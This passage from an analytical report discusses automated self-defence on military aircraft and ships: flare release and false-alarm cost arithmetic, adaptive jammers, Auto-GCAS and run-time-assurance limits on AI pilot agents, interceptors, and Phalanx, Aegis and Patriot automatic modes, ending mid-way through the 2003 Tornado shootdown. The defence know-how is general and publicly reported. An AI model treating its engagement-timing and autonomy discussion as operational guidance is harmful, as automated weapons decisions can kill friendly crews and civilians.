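| Semi-automatic | The crew presses a button | 1.5 s | 1 s |
| Automatic | The software sends the command | 0.1 s | 2.4 s |

Semi-automatic mode only just works in this example. If the warning comes a second late, or the pilot spends that second looking at a map, there is no time to spare. Automatic mode can tolerate either delay. The time budget also leaves out any evasive manoeuvre, which would compete for the pilot's attention during the same few seconds.

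From 6 km, the same missile would take 10 seconds, leaving 7.5 seconds for the decision, which is enough even in manual mode. Software therefore needs to be able to release flares for the sake of speed only against a close shot. But the crew has to set the switch before they know how close the shot will be, so it makes sense to choose the setting that works in the worst case.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

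Speed alone would not justify automatic release if acting on a false alarm did serious harm. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the loss from failing to act on a real one, and *C* the cost of acting on a false one. Ignoring an alarm costs *p* × *L* on average, and acting on it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*, if the response always works. Acting is better when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* / (1 − *p*) > *C* / *L*.

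The left side of the second version is the odds that the alarm is real. If the sensor gives 100 false alarms for every real launch, those odds are 1 to 100, so *C* must be less than a hundredth of *L*.

Flares easily pass this test. Suppose the aircraft and its crew are worth $100 million, in the crude way that such calculations value lives, and a burst of flares costs $5,000. Acting on a false alarm would be justified even if it cost up to $1 million, 200 times the price of the burst. Even if flares worked only half the time, the limit would be $500,000, because they would prevent half as much loss.

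Besides costing money, false alarms can empty the dispenser. The ALE-39, an older dispenser, holds up to 60 decoys according to FAS, enough for ten bursts of six. In the extreme case that all 101 alarms came in random order during a single flight, the real missile would have only about a 10% chance of being among the first ten, so the dispenser would probably be empty when it arrived. With two alarms per flight and a full reload after each landing, the same ratio of false alarms would not empty the dispenser. A squadron therefore needs to know how many alarms to expect per flight as well as how many are false. Lasers and jammers avoid this problem because they don't use up decoys.

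An automatic response could also be a missile fired at an unidentified aircraft. If that aircraft and its crew are valued as highly as one's own, *C* equals *L*, and firing is justified only if the alarm is more likely real than false. At 100 false alarms per real one, the software would shoot at 100 harmless aircraft for every attacker. An interceptor aimed at an incoming missile falls between these cases, because the harm from a false alarm depends on what the interceptor might hit.

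The formula also has a moral weakness, because it adds up losses as if one person bore them all, when the crew gains the protection and people on the ground may be harmed. Most flares are a fire hazard and may be too risky to use over cities, according to the Congressional Research Service, although the Pentagon had developed newer decoys that might be safer. *C* may be little more than the price of the flares over the sea, but it could include houses and lives over a town or a dry forest.

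American officials faced this problem when they considered fitting airliners with missile defences. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security warned that it was still unclear how safe people on the ground would be if a false alarm set off the equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Civilian Flights from Missiles* recounts that the department's programme ended in fiscal year 2008 with two certified prototypes, both directed infrared systems rather than flare dispensers. Such systems avoid the fire risk, but RAND, a research organisation, had estimated that fitting them to 6,800 passenger jets would cost about $11 billion, plus $2.1 billion a year for maintenance.

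### Failures and side effects

In December 2003 a shoulder-fired missile hit an engine of an American C-17 transport that had just left Baghdad. Another hit a larger C-5 transport the following month. Both aircraft carried missile defences, and both landed safely. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2006 report, a senior Air Force official said nothing indicated that the defences had malfunctioned. The official speculated that the position of the sensors and the aircraft's altitude and manoeuvring had contributed.

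If so, the equipment worked as designed and still did not protect the aircraft. Yet these failures left the crews in roughly as much danger as they would have been in with no defences. The important difference with a weapon is that a mistake can mean attacking somebody who was in no danger before. The main risk of trusting an automatic decoy is probably that overconfident crews will fly closer to missiles than they would without it.

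The F-15's new suite, the Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS), combines radar warning, jamming and decoys. The Air Force plans to fit it to 99 F-15Es and every F-15EX. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reports in *F-15 Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS)* that the system's self-diagnosis sometimes wrongly indicated a fault during test flights. Such a false alarm could lead a crew to distrust working equipment or abandon a mission, though it wouldn't waste flares. DOT&E's assessment of the effects is classified.

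Jamming can also harm the side that uses it. DARPA (2021), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, wrote that "mission-compromising interference" hampered the military's radio systems, and that some of it came from the systems' own signals. The agency was developing tunable filters to protect wideband radios. An aircraft that carries a jammer, a radar and several radios obviously faces this problem, and a formation of such aircraft faces a bigger one. A jammer that cuts the link to an uncrewed wingman hurts no one directly, but the pilot can no longer tell the wingman to stop.

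### Faster libraries

A stored library works only against signals somebody has already recorded and analysed. This approach was reasonable when a radar's hardware largely fixed its behaviour. Digital radars can change their signals through software, so a jammer may receive a signal that matches nothing in its library or matches the wrong entry.

Of the responses tried so far, helping people update the library faster has had the clearest results. Angry Kitten, a jamming pod, began as a training device that imitated enemy jammers. It worked so well that the US military adapted it for combat. In an early two-week test, the team updated the pod's mission data file each night to improve its performance against the threats it had met that day, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *New combat pod system wakes up with software updates during test*. The US Navy's programmers can now change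 the pod's responses in days, instead of waiting months for a contractor.

Testers have since shortened the process further. On F-16 fighters they used preprogrammed files, but the HC-130J, a rescue aircraft, has room for engineers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Angry Kitten’ EW Pod Tested on Search-and-Rescue HC-130* describes how the engineers changed jamming techniques during the flight, using feedback from the test range. In tests reported in April 2026, the HC-130J could also receive new techniques by satellite. Trevithick reports that this cut a process of several days to close to real time between flights.

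By then the pod had flown in combat on F-16s in the war with Iran. Trevithick gives no results from those flights, so they show that the Air Force was willing to use the pod but not how well it worked.

In all of these cases, a person still works out what the unfamiliar radar is doing and writes the response, even if that person sits in the back of the same aircraft. Tegler recounts in *Aerospace Testing International* that researchers at Georgia Tech originally wanted machine learning to choose the best jamming response in real time. In 2026, Trevithick still called a system that adapts by itself mid-mission the "holy grail" of the field.

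### Jammers that learn

DARPA began looking for such a system in 2012 with its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme (ARC). Military and Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012) describes the planned design as a closed loop, in which the system would use the results of its jamming to improve it. According to DARPA, the software would:

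1. Isolate an unknown radar signal among hostile, friendly and neutral ones.
2. Deduce what threat the radar poses.
3. Create and transmit a signal to counter it.
4. Assess from the radar's behaviour whether the countermeasure is working.

This jammer generates its own response rather than selecting a stored one, as conventional jammers do. A sister programme, Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare, used the same approach against enemy communications.

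According to Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project*, Louis Trebaol, who managed the work at BAE Systems, said the second phase had shown that the system could characterise advanced threats and adapt to counter them in a closed-loop test environment. The next step was to test it against the most advanced radars in the American inventory. The simulator results are encouraging, but their relevance to combat depends on how closely the simulated radars resemble an enemy's.

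Air & Space Forces Magazine uses "cognitive" electronic warfare to mean AI or machine learning that analyses signals and determines how best to jam or deceive their source. The company behind EPAWSS said the suite demonstrated this capability on two F-15EXs during the Northern Edge exercise in 2023. DOT&E's public assessment doesn't mention the claim. A model trained beforehand would also fit the magazine's definition, so the word "cognitive" isn't enough to tell whether the software learned anything in flight.

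The F-35 offers a better-documented example of this more limited kind of learning. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February that an AI model had identified the sources of ambiguous signals during a test flight in Nevada and shown its answer on the pilot's display. The model ran on the jet's own computers (Breaking Defense, 2026). After the flight, engineers labelled signals from new sources, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight, so the model did not change in the air. The pilot also saw the existing system's identification, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*, and so could notice when the two disagreed. Lockheed Martin's announcement did not include an error rate.

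An F-35 pilot might use the same identification to avoid a radar, jam it or bomb it. The false-alarm calculation shows that a model good enough for avoiding or jamming a radar may not be good enough for bombing it, yet the display may look identical in each case. Requiring the pilot to release the weapon helps only if the pilot knows how far to trust the identification.

Other air forces are also buying this technology. Germany has ordered Saab's Arexis electronic warfare suite for its Eurofighter jets. Airforce Technology reported that Helsing, a European defence company, would integrate its AI software, Cirra, into the suite over three years. The order that includes AI had official approval by December 2025 and was worth about €258 million to Saab, according to ASDNews' *Saab Receives Approval for Arexis Order* (2025). In August 2026 the US Air Force gave Pacific Defense and Perceptronics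 a 12-month contract for AI-enabled airborne electronic warfare, according to AirPro News' *USAF Awards AI Electronic Warfare Contract to Pacific Defense* (2026). These contracts are good evidence of demand, but they don't show that any air force has fielded a jammer that generates new responses in flight.

### Testing a system that changes

Even a suite that relies on a stored library is hard to test. The Air Force finished EPAWSS's main operational test in January 2024, and DOT&E judged the suite effective in the conditions tested. But its performance in modern combat environments was "unknown", because the open-air ranges could not reproduce them. On the ground, testers had measured the jamming against two closed-loop simulators, which react to the jammer. The limited ground and flight results were inconsistent, although both suggested that the jamming was potentially effective.

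The Air Force also failed to collect comparison data from flights without EPAWSS. Without that data, when an F-15 survives a simulated attack with its jammer on, testers can't tell whether the jammer saved it or the attack would have missed anyway. Better ranges alone would not fix this. Even on a good range, the Air Force has a reason to hold back, because it doesn't want to reveal the suite's full capabilities in open-air testing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared ‘Effective’*. In its fiscal year 2025 report, DOT&E still told the Air Force to include advanced, realistic threats in tests of the F-15EX.

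DOT&E found the software for writing EPAWSS's mission data files hard to use and too slow for the Air Force's requirements, and the 36th Electronic Warfare Squadron documented 20 deficiencies in the current version. These problems support the case for learning systems, which might not have to wait for a new file, but also for simply improving the software that people use.

A jammer that learns in flight is harder to test than one with a fixed library. With a fixed library, a tester can play a recorded radar signal and check that the jammer gives the response listed in the file. Repeating the test a month later with the same file should give the same result. A learning jammer's response may depend on signals it received ten minutes earlier, so two jammers with identical software could behave differently after different flights. Testers could turn off the learning while they examine the software,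 but they would then not be testing how the jammer learns.

The enemy's radar may also be adapting. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025), a survey of the research, describes radars that redesign their signals in response to jamming and treats the contest as a game in which each side adjusts to the other. In such a game, a jammer's success rate against one opponent is a poor guide to its success against another. The jammer also has to estimate its success from the radar's transmissions, because it has no access to the operator's screen. If the radar changed its signal for an unrelated reason, the jammer could mistakenly learn that its jamming caused the change.

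If a learning jammer counts as a weapon system, the US directive's testing rules apply to it even without a senior review. Its developers would have to meet those rules on test ranges that could not fully test a more conventional suite. DOT&E described the shortages as common to all electronic warfare assessments, so a new programme would probably face them too.

### Why mistakes seem tolerable

Paul Tilghman, who managed ARC at DARPA, argued that none of this should stop jammers from acting alone. He said in AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, published during the programme's later testing, that electronic warfare was an excellent area for developing AI because "we're not asking AI to control a lethal system". A bad decision would do little harm because the system could correct it almost immediately, while failing to act could do great harm. In the formula, *C* is small and *L*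 is large.

This argument is convincing when a jammer wastes a second on the wrong technique. It is weaker when the jammer interferes with friendly forces, because the jammer may not detect its mistake. ARC's software measured its success by the behaviour of the enemy's radar, which doesn't show whether a friendly radio has gone silent. Somebody else has to notice the silence and trace it to the jammer. A software correction also can't undo what happened in the meantime, such as a missed warning.

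BAE Systems argues instead, in its guide to autonomous electronic warfare, that these products are not autonomous weapons because they carry out specified commands under human supervision and so have a "human on the loop". But the US directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous too. Its exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force is a much better reason to spare jammers from senior review, though it would not cover the "kinetic counterattacks" that BAE lists among possible responses.

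Tilghman said jammers could be autonomous, but only "within the right constrained profile". The article doesn't specify the constraints, but a sensible profile might forbid the jammer to transmit on certain frequencies, above a certain power or outside a certain area. Testers could check such limits without predicting every response the software might learn, especially if separate hardware or fixed code enforced them. The people who write the profile would then decide in advance which friendly and civilian signals the jammer must not disrupt.

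## Software that takes the controls to save the aircraft

Unlike a jammer, which works while the pilot goes on flying, Auto-GCAS takes control of a jet to keep it from hitting the ground. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in September 2014. In the last two months of that year, two F-16 pilots became disoriented and died in separate crashes, one in the Gulf of Mexico and one near a base in the Middle East, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes like these, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

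In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, or nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning and the instructor, shouting over the radio, both told the student to pull up, but the student could not respond. Pilots who black out this way are incapacitated for 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers*, 2025). The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

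### Finding the last safe moment

Auto-GCAS uses no machine learning, as Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, point out. It repeats a fixed calculation throughout the flight:

1. The software predicts the path the jet would follow if an automatic recovery began now.
2. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
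3. While the path clears the terrain, the pilot keeps full control.
4. When the path touches the buffered terrain, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g.
5. Once the jet is on course to clear the ground, the software returns control to the pilot.

The software predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery started now. A jet can point straight at a hillside without triggering the system as long as that path clears the ridge, so a pilot can still dive at a target.

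In an illustrative case, an F-16 dives at 45 degrees and a constant 200 m/s, losing about 140 m of height every second. If the roll takes one second, the aircraft loses 140 m while rolling. About 1 g of the 5 g pull offsets gravity, leaving 4 g to bend the flight path into a curve of radius 200² / (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,020 m. The aircraft loses another 1,020 × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 300 m as it levels out along that curve. The recovery therefore has to start at least 440 m above the ground, plus any buffer.

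Engineers programmed the F-16's computer to use a single manoeuvre to escape from every dive, although they could have had it work out the best escape each time. They chose the single manoeuvre because they could verify it in advance and pilots already knew it from their training.

A faulty sensor could make the system dangerous. If the navigation unit were bad, for example, the software might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto-GCAS therefore checks its hardware and data, and does not act if a system it depends on has failed, which leaves the pilot in control but without the protection. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If real emergencies resemble the tests, that is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.18% (3 / 1,670, the usual 95% bound).

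### Why the software waits

The collision avoidance system's designers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" last. Hobbs and colleagues call this order critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. Pilots can switch the system off if they find it annoying.

In 1995, researchers tested what pilots would tolerate by having them fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a hard recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The researchers concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would have pulled up already. In the example above, 1.5 seconds is about 210 m of height. The software should therefore act below 650 m, to avoid interrupting pilots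 who have the dive under control, but no lower than 440 m, the last height at which the jet can still avoid the ground.

The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand or turn the system off. It has two protection levels, "norm" and "min", and "min" shrinks the safety buffer for very low flying. Auto-GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the jet is too slow to complete the manoeuvre.

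Letting pilots interrupt a recovery is risky when they are disoriented. Disorientation is the most common cause of the dangerous dives and banks that Auto-GCAS has corrected, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Unlike the student over Arizona, a disoriented pilot is awake and may be sure that the jet is level. If that pilot overrides the recovery, the jet could crash. The designers seem to have accepted this risk so that pilots can override the software when it is wrong.

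Both papers by Hobbs support the worry about false alarms by citing the same single pilot in a psychological study, who thought that one needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. This evidence is thin, but the designers were still sensible to act on it, because *C* in the false-alarm formula here includes the chance that a pilot flies unprotected from then on, whereas for decoys it was little more than the price of some flares.

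Pilots' attitudes appear to have changed. Mark Ruddell, an engineer at the Air Force Safety Center, recalled pilots telling him in early meetings, "I don't like the computer flying my airplane". By 2022 they were asking him when their own aircraft would get the system (Cremedas, 2022, *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES*). Ruddell had campaigned for it, so he isn't a neutral witness. In a civilian case in December 2025, a King Air, a small business aircraft, lost cabin pressure and its Garmin Autoland system took over. The pilots put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious, but they let the software land the aircraft in Colorado (AIN, 2026).

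The US Navy took the same care over false alarms with its own version, the Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System. It made 64 test flights on older F/A-18 Hornets between 2023 and 2025, and used 16 of them to look for needless warnings and recoveries. The commander of one test squadron said that any system that takes control from a pilot required "extreme diligence" (Briggs, 2026, *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*). The Hornet's throttles are manual, so the software can raise the nose but cannot add power. The Navy planned to start installing the system in 2026, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026) reports that the newer Super Hornets and Growlers will also get automatic recovery. The Navy says this could have prevented several fatal crashes over two decades, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision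 Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025).

### How many pilots it has saved

The latest Air Force figure for the F-16, given by Hobbs and Li in November 2023, is 13 pilots saved in 12 aircraft. A year earlier, the Air Force Safety Center counted 15 people saved in 11 F-16s and three F-22s. Adding those three F-22s to the newer F-16 figure would make 16 pilots in 15 aircraft.

These totals are inexact. In April 2022 the Safety Center had already credited the system with saving 12 F-16s, one more than in its November count. Cremedas reports that the Safety Center counted all three F-22 incidents as saves, but Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto-GCAS, considered only one a definite save. To count an incident as a save, an investigator must judge that the pilot would not have recovered in time, which is harder when the pilot was confused than when the pilot was unconscious. Even excluding two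 of the F-22 incidents, the system has saved more than a dozen people.

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's fact page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind. Auto-GCAS worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of a study of crash data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a colonel who was both a pilot and a physician, found that the study counted accidents without dividing them by hours flown. His corrected figures showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical faults.

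### Avoiding other aircraft

Airliners carry a collision warning system that tells the pilots how to avoid another aircraft but leaves the flying to them. Eurocontrol, which oversees European airspace, examined 1,184 warnings over a year and found that only 38% of pilots followed the correct procedure, according to Air Freight News' *Pilots mishandle mid-air crash warnings, European report finds*. These pilots were awake and trained, so there is an argument for letting software act even when pilots aren't incapacitated.

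Lockheed Martin and the US government have developed software that automatically steers fighters away from mid-air collisions, and have combined it with Auto-GCAS. The software chooses among nine manoeuvres and, like the ground system, waits until the last instant to act, so that pilots can still practise dogfighting at close range. Avoiding another jet is harder than avoiding terrain because the jet moves, so the aircraft must exchange their positions and speeds over a fast, encrypted data link. According to AFRL, the algorithms did well in flight tests in 2017, but no suitable link existed for everyday use, and the laboratory expected the F-35 to have the same problem after tests planned for 2022. By then the Air Force had lost an average of one F-16 a year to mid-air collisions.

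### Agents that learned to fly

Auto-GCAS holds the controls for a few seconds and flies one manoeuvre, while DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme let machine-learning agents fly whole dogfights in the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. In December 2022 the agents fought simulated opponents, and they later flew against crewed F-16s. Edwards Air Force Base said the programme was the first to use machine learning in flight-critical systems, and the commandant of the base's Test Pilot School said the team had shown that this could be done "safely and responsibly".

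Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in 2024 while software flew a simulated dogfight. Test pilots fly aboard the aircraft so that they can disengage the software, so Kendall was trusting the whole arrangement, including the crew, and not only the software.

In 2025 the school used the jet for Have Remy, a project on evading surface-to-air missiles. Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's research arm, built the AI agents with the school's students. Lockheed Martin disclosed the project on 23 February 2026 in *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit*.

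According to the magazine Aerospace America, engineers developed dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations whose conditions changed at random. An agent trained in a single simulator can come to depend on that simulator's quirks, so training under varied conditions should help it do better in a real aircraft, provided that real conditions fall within the range it trained on. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, where students sat in the cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air. At least five agents reached the final stage, about half a dozen flights over Edwards in the autumn of 2025.

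Each flight had a crew of two, who took off manually, chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent flew the jet against a simulated missile. The crew took back control when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit, and then landed or set up another run. The flights covered over 100 test points, the individual conditions that testers plan to check. When an agent misbehaved, engineers could reproduce the problem in simulation and send a correction to the jet within hours.

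The agents mostly rolled and pulled, or wove from side to side, much as a fighter pilot might. Once, an agent that needed to go left banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats and ended in a dive. Lieutenant James Wang, who sat in the front seat for one of the flights, called it "extremely nauseating".

Neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force has published how many missiles the agents evaded. The participants said they wanted to know whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to a real jet, and they agreed that it did. They did not judge the tests by the number of evasions because some scenarios were impossible to survive. Their conclusion is plausible, but everyone quoted took part in the project, and one works for Lockheed Martin.

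### What Have Remy left out

Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* says that the onboard AI detected the missile. But the flights involved no real missile, so they could not test whether real sensors would detect one in time. A real warning may come late, give the wrong direction or be false.

The published accounts do not mention false warnings. These could matter more for software that flies the jet than for software that releases flares, because a needless dive could ruin an attack, knock out an unprepared pilot or take the jet into the path of its wingman. The accounts also do not describe an agent facing two missiles at once, when a turn that defeats one could expose the jet to the other. The Aviationist notes that evading a missile also involves flares, chaff and jamming, but the published results cover only the flying.

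Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* likens the project to Auto-GCAS, which also takes the controls in an emergency. But Auto-GCAS compares the aircraft's path with a map that seldom changes, flies a manoeuvre every pilot recognises, and acts only after an alert pilot would have done so. A missile changes course in response to the aircraft, and waiting for the pilot to react first could miss the best moment to turn. The pilot is also more likely to be awake during a missile attack and to have their own plan. If they don't understand why the jet has just banked what seems the wrong way, they might grab the controls halfway through a manoeuvre that was working.

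### Fixed limits around a learned pilot

Engineers can put limits on an agent without understanding everything it has learned. In run time assurance, a simple, well-tested program monitors a complicated pilot, human or artificial, and intervenes only when the aircraft is about to break a safety limit. Auto-GCAS already does this for human pilots. Engineers can also retrain the agent without verifying the monitor again, which would suit a project that changes its software within hours.

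Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler version on the X-62A. Like Auto-GCAS, their software predicts whether a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, would still keep the aircraft within its limits. But it does not switch abruptly from the pilot to the autopilot. It mixes their commands according to a number λ between 0 and 1, which rises as the aircraft gets closer to a limit. In its simplest form:

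command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

If the pilot pulls for 6 g, the backup manoeuvre requires 1 g and λ is 0.4, the aircraft gets 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4 g. When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot notices nothing.

Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, pilots tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position, and the software enforced every limit. Because the pilots were human, the flights do not show how the software would perform with a learned agent, although the theory applies to both. The mathematical guarantee also holds only as far as the model of the aircraft is accurate, and a jet with battle damage may no longer match the model.

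Somebody must still choose the limits. A minimum altitude that is sensible in training could block the only dive that would defeat a missile. If the pilot may lower that minimum in combat, as Auto-GCAS's "min" mode allows, the agent has more room to escape but less protection against hitting the ground.

### Who else could get hurt

Few people object to Auto-GCAS, although it overrules the pilot when lives are at stake. The usual explanation is that the software uses no force against anyone else. The US directive does not cover software that only flies the aircraft, so it would not cover software that manoeuvres to evade a missile either.

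The explanation is right about the purpose of these systems, but other people may still bear some of the risk. The crew bear most of it, but they also gain the most and can switch the system off, and without an automatic recovery they would usually die. It is less clear that the benefit justifies the risk in missile evasion, because the warning may be false and a competent pilot might have done as well.

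These systems can also endanger wingmen. Auto-GCAS checks its recovery path against the terrain but not against other aircraft, so a jet that pulls up hard could hit one flying just above it. The designers required the system to let pilots fly in close formation. Activating late makes such collisions rarer but doesn't rule them out, which is a good reason to finish the data link for the combined system. A learned agent that dives in an unexpected direction is a greater danger to the rest of the formation, and Have Remy's published results do not cover that risk.

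People on the ground mostly benefit from Auto-GCAS, since it prevents crashes that could hit them. Software that evades missiles could be worse for them, because a missile that loses its target may come down in a town. The same thing can happen when a human pilot evades a missile, and no one expects the pilot to accept being hit to prevent it.

Software that flies an aircraft without a target might also have skills that are useful in an attack. In 2026 the X-62A flew 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed jet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. No one fired at the jet, but closing in on an aircraft is a large part of attacking it.

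## Destroying the incoming weapon

An aircraft that can't outmanoeuvre, jam or decoy a missile might still survive by shooting it down. In the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center interview *PEO discusses future of Mobility*, Kevin Stamey, who manages the US Air Force's tanker and transport programmes, said that decoys and electronic attack work against only some missiles, whereas a direct hit stops a missile whatever its seeker. He called shooting missiles down "sort of a last line of protection" for when everything else has failed. But a mistaken shot, unlike a wasted flare, could kill the crew of a friendly jet.

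### Interceptors and lasers for aircraft

The US Air Force Research Laboratory began work on a small interceptor, the Miniature Self-Defense Munition, in 2015. It wanted a very agile missile about a metre long, roughly a third as long as the Sidewinder missile that fighters carry, according to The War Zone's *Mini Missiles Used To Shoot Down Incoming Missiles Eyed For USAF Tanker*. Raytheon won a further contract in 2020 to develop a version ready for flight tests, but it does not appear to have shown even a concept in public. Lockheed Martin also worked on a design in which, according to Air Force Magazine, the pilot would fire the interceptor after a sensor had detected a missile. This would make the system semi-autonomous.

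The US Navy asked companies for similar ideas in 2018, mainly for tankers and transports, and suggested that future drones might carry the system too. Helicopters have come closer to a working defence. In a 2012 test, the Israeli company Rafael intercepted a rocket-propelled grenade with a system adapted from the kind that protects armoured vehicles.

The main American effort in 2026 is the Large Aircraft Survivability Systems programme, which is meant to give tankers and transports their own sensors, processors and defensive weapons. The Air Force plans to spend $508 million on it through 2031, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Arm Tanker, Cargo Aircraft with Active Defenses*. For 2027 it requested $50 million for the sensors and only $18 million to design the weapons and their processor, so the programme is at an early stage. The budget documents describe processors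 that will "decide what threat is inbound and which aircraft is being targeted" and determine the best weapon to use. This description does not specify whether the crew or the software would authorise the shot.

The House Armed Services Committee thought the work was too slow. Its draft defence bill asks the Air Force for a plan to have a first system ready by the end of 2031 (*Lawmakers Want USAF to Move Faster in Arming Tankers with Active Defenses*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

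An aircraft can carry only a few interceptors, a limit that lasers would remove. The Air Force started the Self-Protect High-Energy Laser Demonstrator (SHiELD) in 2016 to put a missile-destroying laser in a pod on a fighter. In April 2019, a substitute laser on the ground shot down several air-launched missiles. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Research Laboratory completes successful shoot down of air-launched missiles* presented this as proof that the technology was on track. But the planned first flight slipped from 2021 to 2025, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Military Laser Weapon Programs Are Facing A Reality Check*. The project ended in 2024 before the pod had been mounted on a fighter, according to Laser Wars' *The Air Force Is Giving Up on Airborne Laser Weapons (For Now)*. The Air Force also abandoned a laser for its AC-130J gunship that year. The infrared lasers that tankers and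 transports already carry have no effect on radar-guided missiles.

An interceptor might leave a pilot little time to approve a shot, especially if the designers want to allow a second shot after a miss. Suppose sensors detect a missile 10 km away that is closing at 1,000 m/s. The interceptor averages 500 m/s and must hit the missile at least 500 m from the aircraft. These figures are illustrative and ignore the aircraft's own movement.

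- **One shot.** The interceptor needs 1 second to fly 500 m, and the missile covers 1,000 m in that second. The interceptor must therefore leave when the missile is 1,500 m away, which gives the pilot or software (10,000 − 1,500) / 1,000 = 8.5 seconds to decide.
- **Two shots.** If the system needs 1 second to see whether the first interceptor missed, the first attempt has to take place 2,500 m away. That interceptor flies for 5 seconds, while the missile covers 5,000 m, so it must leave when the missile is 7,500 m away. This gives 2.5 seconds to decide.

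Allowing for a second attempt takes up 6 of the 8.5 seconds, so designers who want one would have a strong reason to let software fire the first shot.

### Automatic defences on ships and on the ground

Warships and ground batteries have had automatic modes for decades. **Phalanx** is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. When the crew switches it to automatic, it searches for targets, tracks them, fires and checks the result without human approval. It fires only at contacts that are approaching, moving within set speed limits and able to hit the ship. It has no equipment for identifying friendly contacts. An operator can order it to hold fire, but it engages at such short range that the order may come too late. In manual mode, a person must fire the gun.

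**Aegis** connects the radar of an American cruiser or destroyer to its missiles. The crew writes rules called doctrine statements, which can specify a tracked object's speed, height, distance, course and identity. In the most automatic mode, the ship launches missiles at objects that satisfy an active rule. The crew can narrow a rule, for example to fast, low-flying objects from one direction. They can also deactivate it or block launches with a switch. In the other modes, a person authorises the engagement, and how much of it the software prepares depends on the mode.

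**Patriot** is a US Army system that defends against aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies tracks partly by how they fly. In semi-automatic mode, an operator at the battery's console must approve a launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches at tracks it has classified as threats unless the operator holds fire, either on one track or for the whole battery.

Breaking Defense describes the fully automated modes of Patriot and Aegis as a response to massive salvos of fast missiles, which could overwhelm a human operator. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *47 Seconds From Hell* describes a proposal by analysts Bryan Clark and Mark Gunzinger for navies to rely more on such modes, shooting down most missiles 10 to 40 nautical miles from the ship and leaving the decisions to machines. They accept losing the repeated chances to hit a missile that long-range interceptors offer,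 because a large barrage would defeat a long-range defence anyway.

In June 1996, during a naval exercise in the Pacific, the automatic Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* did not distinguish a towed target from the American A-6 attack aircraft pulling it, and hit the aircraft. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had ordered the gun to fire too early, while the A-6 was still within the gun's range.

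### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just started to descend when an American Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, describes how this happened:

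1. The descending Tornado matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a missile that homes in on radars.
2. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated that such a missile was coming directly towards them.
3. The battery sent the aircraft the coded radio challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF) and received no reply.
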